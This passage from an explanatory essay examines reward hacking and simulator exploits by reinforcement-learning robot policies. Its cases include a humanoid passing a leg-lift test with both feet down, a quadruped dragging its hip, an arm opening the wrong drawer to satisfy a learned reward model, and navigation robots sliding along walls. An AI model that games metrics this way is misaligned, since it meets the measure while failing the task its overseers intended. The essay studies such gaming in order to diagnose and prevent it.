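| Same humanoid | Keeps both feet down in a leg-lift exercise | Probably | Inference |
| OP3 | Steps and kicks hard enough to break its knees | Yes, until a gear breaks | Seen on the robot |
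| OP3 | Leans forward to walk faster | No, it often falls | Seen on the robot |
| OP3 | Rolls to the ball instead of walking | Probably | Inference |
| Go1 | Runs with a hip dragging on the ground | No, it falls at the start | Measured on the robot |
| Franka Research 3 arm | Opens the wrong drawer | Yes | Measured on the robot |

### A humanoid with a twisted waist

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a 1.91-metre, 69-kilogram simulated humanoid in Isaac Lab. Bora built the model from the robot's CAD assembly (the computer drawing of all its parts), the same kind of source used for Menagerie models, though this one isn't from Menagerie. The policy controlled ten leg joints and the waist, and learned new skills in four stages over about 14 hours on a laptop.

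Bora worked alone and reports a single line of training, run entirely in simulation with one random seed. The robot's masses come from the density of solid material, and its torque limits aren't those of the intended motors. The results can show that a behaviour is possible on a detailed body, but not how common it is.

Bora removed a penalty for turning the waist. The penalty came from the settings of another robot, which turns with its hips, so it seemed out of place here. During training on rough ground without it, the waist turned to its 45° limit and stayed there on every step. This policy earned an average reward of 27.4 and fell 2.8% of the time, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for a corrected policy. The rewards aren't strictly comparable because the correction changed the reward function, but anyone choosing by reward and falls would have picked the policy with the twisted waist.

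Bora's explanation is that a joint missing from the reward still affects it indirectly, for example by shifting the robot's weight. Suppose each radian of twist gains b points, and the reward subtracts μ times the square of the angle q:

score = b × q − μ × q²

Without the penalty, μ is zero and the score rises with the twist angle until the joint hits its stop. The penalty makes the twist much smaller but doesn't eliminate it, because the best angle is then b / (2μ). If b is 0.1 and μ is 0.5, that is 0.1 radians, or about 6°.

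In the final version, Bora gave the waist a target angle and rewarded the policy for matching it. The target was zero half the time and otherwise within 40° of straight ahead. With a target of 34°, one of the resulting policies kept the waist between 28° and 36°.

A real humanoid could also walk with its waist against the stop, so this is probably a reward exploit. Nobody has checked this on hardware, and a motor that pushed against the stop for hours might overheat. But a more accurate joint limit would only change how far the waist twisted, for example to 40° if that were the real limit.

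### Why the robot crept forward

Bora's humanoid also crept forward whenever it was told to stand still. The cause was a common formula for rewarding a robot that matches a commanded speed. When the command is zero and the robot drifts at speed v, the formula gives:

tracking reward = exp(−v² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Bora set it to 0.5 metres per second. A robot that stands still earns 1 point, and one that drifts at 0.05 metres per second earns 0.99. At 0.2 metres per second it earns 0.85, although it would travel 12 metres in a minute.

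Drifting can also bring a benefit. Bora suggests that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still. Call this benefit g(v), so that the total is:

f(v) = exp(−v² / σ²) + g(v)

To see whether standing still is best, we need the slope of f at zero speed. The slope of the first term is:

−(2v / σ²) × exp(−v² / σ²)

The curve peaks at v = 0, so its slope there is zero. The slope of the total at zero speed is therefore g′(0), the slope of the benefit. If g′(0) is positive, the robot scores more by creeping than by standing still.

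We can also estimate how fast it will creep. At low speeds, the tracking reward loses about v² / σ². If the benefit is b × v, the best speed is roughly:

v = b × σ² / 2

With σ at 0.5 and a benefit of 0.5 points per metre per second, this gives about 6 centimetres per second. Halving σ would cut the speed to a quarter, but no value of σ would make it zero.

Bora subtracted a penalty proportional to speed, λ × |v|, whenever the command was zero. The slope at zero speed is then g′(0) − λ, which is negative if λ is larger than g′(0). Bora set λ to 1.5. In the example, each extra centimetre per second gains 0.005 points and loses 0.015, so standing still scores higher. The penalty greatly reduced the creeping, but the robot still drifted at 1 to 4 centimetres per second, or as much as 2.4 metres in a minute.

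The derivation uses no masses, torques or contact forces, so it applies to any body that benefits from drifting. If stepping makes balancing easier, a real robot would have the same incentive to drift. The simulator could still affect the size of the benefit. For example, if soft contacts made standing harder than it should be, more accurate contacts would reduce the creep.

### A leg-lift exercise with both feet on the ground

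Bora also tried to teach the humanoid to stand on one leg by following a reference motion, a list of joint angles over time. The movement started small and was made larger each time the policy passed a test, called a gate. To pass, the policy's joint angles had to be within 0.25 radians (14°) of the reference on average, across ten joints and the whole motion.

The policy passed every time while keeping both feet on the ground. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59°, or 1.03 radians, but only for about three-tenths of the motion. Its contribution to the average was therefore small:

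0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.03 radians

The recorded average, which included the other joints' errors, was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, far below the threshold. An error in the hip alone would have failed the test only if it exceeded 8 radians, more than a full turn. All seven increases passed the gate. A rule against falling didn't help either, because a robot with both feet on the ground rarely falls.

During training, another measurement recorded the foot at 61% to 69% of its target height, but the policy didn't lift the foot at all without the random variation that training adds to the commands. That variation had tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised its centre of mass. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight. Bora's revised test counts the foot as lifted only when it carries less than 1 newton, and judges each joint by its largest error.

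The reference motion was also impossible. With one leg raised, the robot's centre of mass lay 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so a real robot in that pose would topple. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a one-legged stand. Tilting the supporting leg by 20° brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of where it needed to be. The robot could then keep the raised foot off the ground for the whole motion just by playing back the corrected angles.

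A realistic body made this problem harder to avoid because its weight would have pulled it over. The policy had an impossible motion to copy and a large penalty for falling, so it learned the closest safe behaviour. More accurate physics wouldn't have helped, since a real robot could also stand on two feet and pass the same flawed gate.

### Broken knees and forward leans on the OP3

The OP3 is a humanoid robot 51 centimetres tall, and its model was the only one in Menagerie that Google DeepMind graded A+ in 2024. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained simulated OP3s in MuJoCo to play one-against-one soccer, then ran the policies on real robots. They had fitted the simulated motors' damping, friction, armature, gain and torque limit to the recorded motion of a real motor with a known load.

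Early policies took fast steps and kicked hard, and the impacts broke gears in the real robots' knees. Haarnoja and colleagues added a penalty for knee torques above 5 newton metres, based on the forces MuJoCo calculates at the joint. The simulated motor can produce at most 4.1 newton metres, so the penalty seems to target impacts rather than ordinary effort. With this change, the knee gears rarely broke.

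The hard kicks would get a high reward on hardware at first, since a real robot can score a goal and damage its knee in the same movement. The return would fall only once a gear failed. A simulator that modelled gear strength could discourage the kicks by making the simulated knee break too. But MuJoCo already calculated the forces that did the damage, and the reward did not penalise them until the team added a term for them.

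The policies also learned to lean forward, which made them walk faster in simulation but often made the real robot fall. The lean is a simulator exploit by the hardware test, and it appeared even though the team had fitted the simulated motors to measurements. The paper doesn't identify the error responsible. One possibility is the motor model, which assumes each motor produces exactly the torque its controller commands, but the real robots were so sensitive to battery charge that they could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time.

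The team dealt with the lean through the reward as well. The policy earned a full bonus for keeping its torso within 11.5° of upright, and the bonus shrank to zero at 23°. In the final version, a robot that leaned more than 23° lost 0.02 points per step, as much as it would gain by walking 0.2 metres per second faster. This was a substantial penalty, since the finished policy walked at 0.57 metres per second on the real robot. The team also varied friction, delays and other values during training and pushed the simulated robot at random. Without these measures, the real robots fell every step or two.

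Changing the reward sometimes replaced one unwanted behaviour with another. When Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded only goals, the simulated robots never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg, which a real OP3 could probably do too. When the team used its full reward, including a penalty for lying on the ground, the robots got up and then stood still. The team solved this by training one policy to get up and another to score, then using both to guide the final policy.

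The robots also learned some unexpected behaviour that was welcome, such as turning by spinning on a corner of one foot. This turning method worked on hardware, where the robots turned about four times as fast as with the manufacturer's programmed controller.

### A Go1 that dragged its hip

Eureka, which produced a Humanoid that stepped in place in Fu and colleagues' tests, also gave poor results on a realistic quadruped. In Eureka, a language model writes several rewards. The method trains a policy with each reward, measures how well each policy performs the task in simulation, and sends the results back to the language model, which writes improved versions.

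Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for training a Unitree Go1 to run forward at 2 metres per second in Isaac Gym. In one version of the instructions, they gave GPT-4 only that goal. In the other, they also asked for a steady, level torso at a height of 34 centimetres, smooth leg movements, and joints that stayed away from their limits, and said that the policy would run on a real robot.

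Without the safety instructions, GPT-4's final reward was:

exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 × change in commands − 0.25 × rotation speed

With them, it was the product of five terms:

exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5 × height error) × exp(−5 × tilt error) × exp(−0.1 × change in commands) × limit term

The limit term is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, speed can't make up for a bad posture. A robot running at exactly 2 metres per second with its torso at half the intended height keeps 43% of the reward. If it also tilts by 30°, it keeps about 3%. The first reward doesn't include height or tilt, so the same posture doesn't lower that reward as long as the robot holds it steadily.

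The product also rewards speed differently. Its first term peaks sharply at the target speed, so even small errors reduce the reward. Bora's extra cost term has the same effect near zero speed.

Ma and colleagues trained policies with both rewards, without domain randomisation, and tested them on a real Go1.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |
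| Task and safety | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

The policy trained without safety instructions ran on three feet with its hip dragging on the ground. It was 8% faster in simulation, but the real robot fell face-first at the starting line. Ma and colleagues describe the gait as exploiting the simulation. The fall supports this description, though they don't trace it to a particular error in the physics. More accurate simulated motors or contacts might have reduced the reward for this gait.

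The reward still contributed to the problem. The simulated Go1 was the same in both cases, and adding a few sentences to the instructions produced a gait that worked on the robot. Eureka's way of selecting rewards made the problem worse. According to Ma and colleagues, a policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search based on that score tends to favour rewards with no safety terms.

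The safety terms weren't sufficient either, since the robot was still 29% slower on hardware than in simulation. Ma and colleagues next asked GPT-4 to choose ranges for domain randomisation. When they first worked out which ranges the policy could tolerate and included them in the request, the resulting policies averaged 1.66 metres per second on the robot. Without this guidance, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, often triggering the robot's motor protection.

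In a separate task, Ma and colleagues trained a LEAP hand to rotate a cube in a simulator that sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds. To work around this known error through the reward, they told GPT-4 to aim for only 0.25 radians per second, and their measure of success gave no extra credit for going faster. This reduced the benefit of a false reading without correcting the simulator.

### An arm that opened the wrong drawer

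Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example on an arm in *CriticHack*, because they tested both the behaviour and the reward on a real robot, a Franka Research 3. Its task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet when the drawer above was already partly open. The team trained policies in MuJoCo, then ran them on the real arm with a cabinet and cameras arranged to match the simulation.

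The reward came from Robometer, an AI model that takes eight images of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot did what it was told. In simulation, training with this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the share of attempts that failed because the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened raised the success rate by 13.9 points and barely changed how often the arm opened the wrong drawer.

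The same pattern appeared on the real arm, with 120 trials in each row.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| How far the middle drawer opened | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Luo and colleagues explain the result by noting that, under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for all attempts. In simulation, Robometer's scores for the starting policy averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and only 0.32 for all attempts. Most of the other failures achieved little and scored much lower. Training therefore replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes.

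The team also had Robometer score videos of the starting policy on the real arm, to see whether the behaviour would earn a high reward on hardware. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. There were only 10 wrong-drawer failures and 13 successes, but the gap between these failures and the overall average is large. Since the behaviour earns a high reward on the real robot, better physics can't remove it.

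The team removed most of it by changing the images that Robometer received, while keeping the arm and its simulated physics the same. After each simulated attempt, they copied the scene, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because that drawer appeared not to have moved. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer about as rarely as those trained on the drawer's measured position.

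A second task, tested only in simulation, produced a larger effect. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a second cube. In one arrangement, Robometer training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In two others, it eliminated this error. Luo and colleagues had predicted all three results by scoring the starting policy's attempts before training. With the corrected images, the error disappeared from the first arrangement too, and success there rose from 19% to 82%.

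Rewards that depend on camera images have had this weakness for years. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, includes a 2017 case in which a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A physical hand could block a camera's view in the same way.

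## The argument that fidelity reduces exploitation

Better physics can't remove behaviour that would also earn a high reward on the real robot, such as an arm opening the wrong drawer. The claim that realistic models reduce exploitation is therefore about simulator exploits. For these, the claim seems almost obvious, because correcting an error in the simulation should remove the reward for exploiting it. But the argument needs four premises, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

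1. Many degenerate gaits depend on unphysical parameters, such as impossibly strong motors.
2. Realistic parameters make those gaits unprofitable.
3. The richer model doesn't add new errors of comparable size.
4. When behaviour improves after a switch to a realistic model, the model caused the improvement, and other changes made at the same time did not.

### Do degenerate gaits depend on unphysical parameters?

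Some exploits clearly depend on inaccuracies in the robot model. The simulated Open Ant earned high rewards by jittering its feet in a way the real robot couldn't. The jittering stopped when the team changed the motor and contact settings. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* describes a more general problem with motors. The current in a real motor takes time to change, so the torque lags behind the command, and very rapid commands partly cancel out. According to the review, simulators that leave out this lag often encourage policies that are too aggressive or badly timed for hardware.

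It's harder to show that many degenerate gaits work this way, because nobody has counted them. Gaits learned on the Gym bodies can't be tested on hardware because no such robots exist, and the Humanoid's odd gaits probably come more from its reward than from its physics. On realistic bodies, two of the eight cases in the previous section failed on the real robot, but researchers chose which cases to report, so the proportion means little.

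Zakka and colleagues, who built MuJoCo Playground on Menagerie's models, write that reinforcement learning is good at finding policies that earn reward, "but the resulting behavior is often irregular in unexpected ways." They treat this as a normal part of designing a reward, and they made training fast partly so that users could revise their rewards many times. So researchers who work with realistic models still expect odd behaviour, and they usually try to correct it by changing the reward.

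### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) provides the best measurement of how far policies depend on one simulator error. It studied Habitat, a simulator in which robots learn to navigate scanned buildings. When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, Habitat let it slide along the wall, as many video games do. The real robot, a wheeled LoCoBot, stopped as soon as it touched something.

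Sliding raised a robot's score because of how Habitat measured distance. Each forward command moved the robot up to 25 centimetres, and Habitat recorded the straight line between the start and end of the move. When a robot slid around a corner, the recorded path cut through the wall and was shorter than the path the robot had travelled. The main score, SPL, is higher when a robot reaches the goal by a shorter path, so policies learned to use these shortcuts.

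Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and loaded the scan into Habitat. They ran each of nine policies 45 times in the real room and 45 times in the simulated copy, with the same starting points and goals. With sliding on, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely.

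Turning sliding off raised this correlation to 0.844, and raised the correlation for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875. The simulator ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from 9. These figures probably overstate the improvement a little, because the team tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise and chose the one with the highest correlation for the same nine policies. Still, the improvement is large, and the team had identified the sliding exploit before the search.

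The paper also lists each policy's scores, which show how much the policies depended on sliding. The table gives the average SPL for policies trained with sliding and for those trained without it. The simulated scores come from a large set of scanned homes and offices, and the real scores come from the laboratory.

| Training | Simulated test, sliding on | Simulated test, sliding off | Real robot |
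|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding (3 policies) | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Without sliding (6 policies) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Policies trained with sliding lost 44% of their simulated score when sliding was turned off, compared with 28% for those trained without it. This is good evidence that training with an error makes a policy depend on it. But on the real robot, the policies trained with sliding did slightly better on average. That comparison is confounded, because the policies trained without sliding were also trained with simulated motor noise, and the best policy on the robot was one of them. The laboratory may also have had fewer places where sliding would help than a furnished home.

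The study shows that removing the error made the simulator much better at predicting which policies would work, but not that training without the error produced better policies. It therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about exploitation.

Correcting an error also helps only the people who use the correction. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that Habitat still lets robots slide by default, although researchers commonly turn this off. A check of the public code for several navigation methods found that one, FGPrompt, had left sliding on, and running the code confirmed it. MuJoCo's newer motor model is also optional, so it carries a similar risk.

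### What transferred from MuJoCo Playground

If realistic parameters prevent policies from gaining reward through simulator exploits, policies trained on realistic models should keep most of their performance on hardware. The largest set of tests of this with Menagerie models is in MuJoCo Playground, where Zakka and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on real robots without further training (zero-shot transfer).

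| Robot | Task | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | Following speed commands, standing on its front or hind legs, getting up after a fall | All four policies worked |
| Unitree G1 and Booster T1 (humanoids) | Following speed commands | Stable walking and turning on indoor floors |
| Franka Panda arm | Pushing and turning a yoga block into position | 85.7% success in 35 trials |
| Franka Panda arm | Lifting a small block, guided by a camera | Success in all 12 trials |

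The Go1 also coped with uneven ground and moderate pushes. The paper describes the walking robots' results and provides videos but gives no success rates for them, so we can't tell how often they fell.

The results for the arm are more precise. It succeeded in 30 of 35 trials, or 85.7%, with a reported margin of error of 12.2 percentage points. Success meant leaving the block within 3 centimetres and 10° of its target. The median position error was 1.95 centimetres but the mean was 5.28, so a few attempts ended far from the target. Sometimes the arm pushed the block out of its own reach. Twelve successes out of 12 is also limited evidence of reliability, since a policy that works 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

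These results are evidence against large simulator exploits in the policies the team deployed. If the Go1's gait had depended on impossible torque, or the Panda's policy on a contact error, the robots should have failed. The block-pushing test was demanding, like the Minitaur's, because the team picked the version of the policy with the highest success rate in simulation.

But successful transfer is little evidence of how often training produces exploits. Researchers revise the reward and retrain until a policy looks right, and then deploy it. Most exploits would be in the versions they discard, which testing the final version on hardware doesn't measure.

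An early version of the Panda policy moved the block too fast and exceeded the robot's force limit, which made the real arm pause. The team fixed this by adding torque penalties to the reward. The simulated joints already had a torque limit of 8 newton metres, set at roughly what was safe on the real arm, but this limit had not prevented the problem.

### New errors in richer models

A realistic model has more parts and parameters than a Gym body, so it has more places for errors. The Go1's file, for example, probably gives its knee too little armature, and a feet-only collision model lets the legs pass through each other. These errors are not necessarily small just because the robot is real.

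Successful transfer to a real robot is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because policies can transfer from models with known errors. In 2024, Google DeepMind gave its models of the Go1, the G1 and the Panda a grade of B, meaning that some of their values were unrealistic, but policies trained in simulation still worked on all three real robots. (The maintainers later revised the G1's gains.) The unrealistic values may not have mattered for these tasks, or the training method may have kept the policies from relying on them.

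Adding realism can also make a simulator worse. Kadian and colleagues added random errors to the simulated LoCoBot's movements, using a noise model that other researchers had built from motion-capture measurements. The simulator predicted real performance best with this noise set to zero, even though perfectly exact movements are unrealistic. The team suggests that the noise model may not have matched the conditions in their laboratory.

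One result in the same study supports adding detail. When the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned room, the correlation between simulated and real performance fell by 23%. Because the accurate scan helped but the questionable noise model did not, each addition should be tested separately.

*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real scores before and after system identification for 14 combinations of robot and task. The tasks include sorting objects and handling clothes, and the score is the average share of a task's stages that the robot completed. The gap between the simulated and real scores shrank in eight combinations, grew in one and stayed the same in five. The average gap fell from 0.055 to 0.044.

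If identification were as likely to widen a gap as to narrow it, at least eight of the nine changes would be improvements only about 2% of the time. But that calculation treats the tasks as independent, and several used the same robot. The average gap fell by a third for one robot model with six tasks but barely changed for another with seven. Overall, the scores had agreed well even before identification, with a correlation of 0.95.

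This is fairly good evidence that identification usually, but not always, makes a simulator more accurate. It doesn't test exploitation, because Yang and colleagues trained their policies on data from real robots and used the simulator only to evaluate them, so training could not adapt the policies to the simulator's errors. A simulator can predict how well such policies perform and still contain errors that a policy trained inside it would learn to exploit.

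### What changed along with the model

Suppose a team replaces the Ant with a Go1 and sees far fewer strange gaits. The team could attribute the improvement to the robot model only if it knew that nothing else had changed, but in Playground almost everything else also differs from the Gym tasks.

The biggest difference is the reward. The Ant's reward increases with its speed, with no upper limit. Playground's walking robots instead get the most reward for moving at the commanded speed, which for the Go1 is at most 1.5 metres per second forward. A robot that exploited a physics error to move at 50 metres per second, as the cartwheeling HalfCheetah did, would lose nearly all of its reward for following the command. This removes much of the incentive to exploit errors that increase speed, regardless of the robot model.

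Zakka and colleagues list 16 reward terms for walking tasks, though a particular task may not use them all. Only two measure how well the robot follows its commands. The rest concern how it moves and include penalties for high torque, tilting and sudden changes in motor commands. Many of these directly discourage the degenerate gaits seen on the Gym bodies.

Some of the other measures make up for the lack of a power limit on the Go1's simulated motors. When training the Go1 to get up after a fall, the team ended an episode when power use exceeded 400 watts, then trained the policy further with a penalty for joint speed. For handstands, they gradually lowered the limit from 400 watts to 200. A single simulated thigh motor can exceed 400 watts, so these rules prevent some of the motion that the motor model wrongly allows. A better motor model could also prevent some of that motion.

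The team also used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's values during training so that a policy can't rely on any one setting. For the walking robots, they varied the ground friction, payload, centres of mass, armature and small errors in the joint angles, and added noise to the sensors. For the Panda, they varied the starting positions and delayed commands and observations by random amounts.

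The paper reports no hardware tests of a Menagerie model without these measures, or of a cruder model with them. Its results show that the whole method works, but not how much the robot models contribute.

### Hiding unreliable details in noise

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate to prevent exploitation if its unreliable parts are made too unpredictable to exploit. Jakobi used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning, but both methods search for a controller with a high simulated score and can pick one that depends on the simulator's errors.

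Jakobi divides a simulation into two parts. The "base set" contains the interactions that the behaviour needs and that the simulator models reasonably well, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The "implementation aspects" are everything else the simulator needs to run, which may have no basis in reality. The designer varies these at random from one trial to the next, enough that no controller can do well consistently by relying on them. The designer also varies the base set, but only slightly, so that controllers can tolerate small errors in it.

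A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose a trick adds B points to the return when some detail of the simulator has a particular value, and costs L points when it doesn't. If the detail has that value in a fraction p of the trials, the trick's average effect is:

average gain = p × B − (1 − p) × L

A fixed simulator error is present in every trial, so a policy that exploits it gains points every time. Suppose a sliding gait gains 300 points on a slippery floor but loses 700 on a normal one because the robot falls. If half of the trials have a slippery floor, the gait loses 200 points on average. It gains points on average only if more than 70% of the trials have one. Varying the floor between trials can therefore make the exploit not worthwhile, even though the physics is no more accurate.

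The variation has to happen between trials, because a controller can exploit a fixed level of noise like any other feature of the simulator. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and others added more sensor and motor noise than the real robot had and kept it at the same level in every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise and failed badly on the real robot.

Jakobi tested the idea on the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres wide. It had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light came from, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and didn't contain a T-junction. Instead, it moved the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the simulator made the sensor readings from that area high in some trials, low in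 others and random in the rest. The controllers that evolved to do consistently well in simulation also worked robustly on the real robot.

Jakobi's result counts against the view that fidelity is necessary to prevent exploits. It also suggests another explanation for Playground's success with B-grade models, since randomising the uncertain values could have stopped the policies from exploiting them.

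The approach has limits, some of which Jakobi acknowledges. The designer has to work out which details are unreliable, and Jakobi calls this the hardest part. If the simulator varies too much, no controller learns the task. A small wheeled robot is also a favourable case, because it can't fall over and can ignore much of its surroundings. A walking robot depends on how its feet grip the floor and how much torque its motors produce, so these belong in the base set and have to be modelled roughly right.

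A policy could also exploit simulator errors that randomisation doesn't cover. The randomised physical values that Zakka and colleagues list for their walking robots don't include the softness of contacts, the time step or the loss of motor torque at high speed. A policy might also learn to use an exploit only when it will work. For example, a policy that can detect its feet slipping could use the sliding gait only on slippery floors.

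### A quadruped that didn't need randomisation

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that randomisation is not the main reason policies transfer. The researchers trained walking, trotting and pacing policies for the Laikago, an earlier quadruped from Unitree, in the Isaac Gym simulator. They did not vary any physical values during training, and the policies worked on the real robot. Earlier researchers had tried to transfer similar gaits directly to the same type of robot and failed.

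Xie and colleagues found two likely causes of the difference. The earlier work used much stiffer joint controllers and didn't give its policies an estimate of how fast the body was moving. The team tested each choice with and without randomisation. The table shows the largest delay and the strongest sideways push the policies could handle in simulation, and whether they worked on the robot.

| Policy | Randomised training | Delay tolerated | Push tolerated | On the robot |
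|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot, soft joints | No | 17 ms | 50 N | Worked |
| Trot, stiff joints | No | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
| Trot, stiff joints | Yes | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |
| Pace, with body speed | No | 17 ms | 43 N | Worked |
| Pace, without body speed | No | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| Pace, without body speed | Yes | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |

Randomisation made the policies much better at handling delays, but this helped little because the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds. It didn't fix either of the bad designs, and it lowered the top speed of the trot with soft joints from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Xie and colleagues conclude that randomisation is sometimes neither necessary nor sufficient, and recommend varying only the values that tests show to matter.

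The effect of joint stiffness makes this weaker evidence for fidelity than it first appears. A fixed model was good enough here without randomisation, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically within 5% of the true value. But the team could set the same stiffness in simulation as on the robot, so the stiff version of the model wasn't obviously less accurate than the soft one. The policies differed in how much they depended on the simulator being right.

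With soft joints, the actual joint angles stayed far from their targets, and the policy used the targets mainly to control force. With stiff joints, the legs followed their targets closely, and the gait depended on each foot landing at the expected moment. If a foot hadn't landed by then, the robot sometimes kicked it backwards through the air. An error in contact timing that is harmless to a policy with soft joints can therefore make one with stiff joints fail.

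The Laikago results also don't show that an accurate model prevents degenerate gaits. The reward measured how closely the robot followed a rough sketch of the intended gait, so cartwheeling or dragging a hip would have offered little advantage. The simulator also overestimated how well the robot could climb. In simulation, the trotting policies could climb slopes of about 11° and the pacing ones about 13°, but the policies the team tested on the real robot managed only 4°.

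### When realism gets in the way of learning

A realistic model may also make a task harder to learn. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues that this happens with large humanoids. Its example is the Apollo humanoid, made by Apptronik, where some of the authors work.

The argument starts with how a policy explores. Early in training, the policy sends random target angles to the joints, which makes a light robot stutter. The stutter soon turns into rapid little steps that help the robot learn to stand and then walk, though such jitter would be a fault in a finished policy.

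A larger robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up, and its motors don't keep pace. The required stiffness kp depends on the inertia I that the joint has to move and the natural frequency ω at which it should respond:

kp = I × ω²

The inertia grows with m × L², where m is the mass and L is the length of the limb, and ω² falls in proportion to 1 / L. The stiffness therefore grows with m × L. If every dimension of a robot increases by a factor c, its mass grows by c³ and its limbs by c:

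kp grows by c³ × c = c⁴

The maximum torque of a motor grows roughly with its volume, which is c³. Dividing one by the other gives:

kp / maximum torque grows by c

In a robot twice the size, the motor therefore reaches its limit at half the angle error. The Go1's knee reaches its torque limit when the target is 58° away, and by this rule the knee of a Go1 twice as large would reach it at 29°. Random targets would keep pushing the motors to full torque, and the policy would learn little from them. According to Morgenstein and colleagues, engineers can either use realistic stiffness and accept slow learning, or use soft joints and get a policy that learns well but transfers badly.

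Their solution is to train two policies. The first learns in Isaac Lab on a simplified Apollo with soft joints and no joint friction, delays, or limits on torque or speed. Meanwhile, a separate neural network learns to predict the robot's next pose and which feet will be on the ground. The team then trains the second policy in MuJoCo, on a detailed model they have checked against the hardware, and rewards the policy for matching those predictions. They report that this policy runs on the real Apollo without further training.

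In this method, the accurate model filters out some simulator exploits. The first stage has ideal conditions for them, but the second policy can't copy a movement that needs more torque than the detailed model allows. A reward exploit could still get through, since the second policy would be rewarded for copying a twisted waist just as it would for copying a good stride. The paper doesn't give success rates or compare the method with training directly on the detailed model, so it shows that the approach can work but not that it's better.

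There is also evidence that realism can help learning. The Minitaur, a much smaller robot, learned to gallop only after its team made the simulated motors more realistic. Whether realism helps or hinders learning probably depends on the robot's size and on which parameter changes.

If realism does slow learning, it is harder to compare a simple body with a realistic one. A policy learns exploits through training, just as it learns a good gait. After the same amount of training, a policy on the realistic body may show fewer exploits only because it has learned less. In that case, the realistic model would only have delayed the exploits, which would still increase reward and could appear with longer training.

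### An open question about identification

Morgenstein and colleagues write that excessive randomisation makes policies too cautious, and that teams have therefore moved towards more careful system identification. Zakka describes closing the gap between simulator and robot as often "the deciding factor" in whether a controller works on hardware. But Zakka ends the chapter on the identification toolbox by asking when improving fidelity through identification "actually improve[s] downstream task performance", and calls this an open question that deserves systematic study.

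The toolbox's best result was a large reduction in the YAM arm's drift, but this doesn't show whether identification reduces exploitation by learned policies. The arm's controller calculated its torques directly from the model, so an error in the model became an error in the torque. A learned policy reacts to sensor readings, so it can correct for some model errors, but its gait may depend on others. Identification should help most when it corrects the errors that the gait depends on, but researchers usually can't tell which those are until a policy fails on the robot.

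Answering Zakka's question would not fully settle whether better models reduce exploitation. A better model could raise a policy's success rate on the real robot while the policy continued to exploit some other error. Correcting a model could also remove an exploit but lead to a new gait that was no better at the task.
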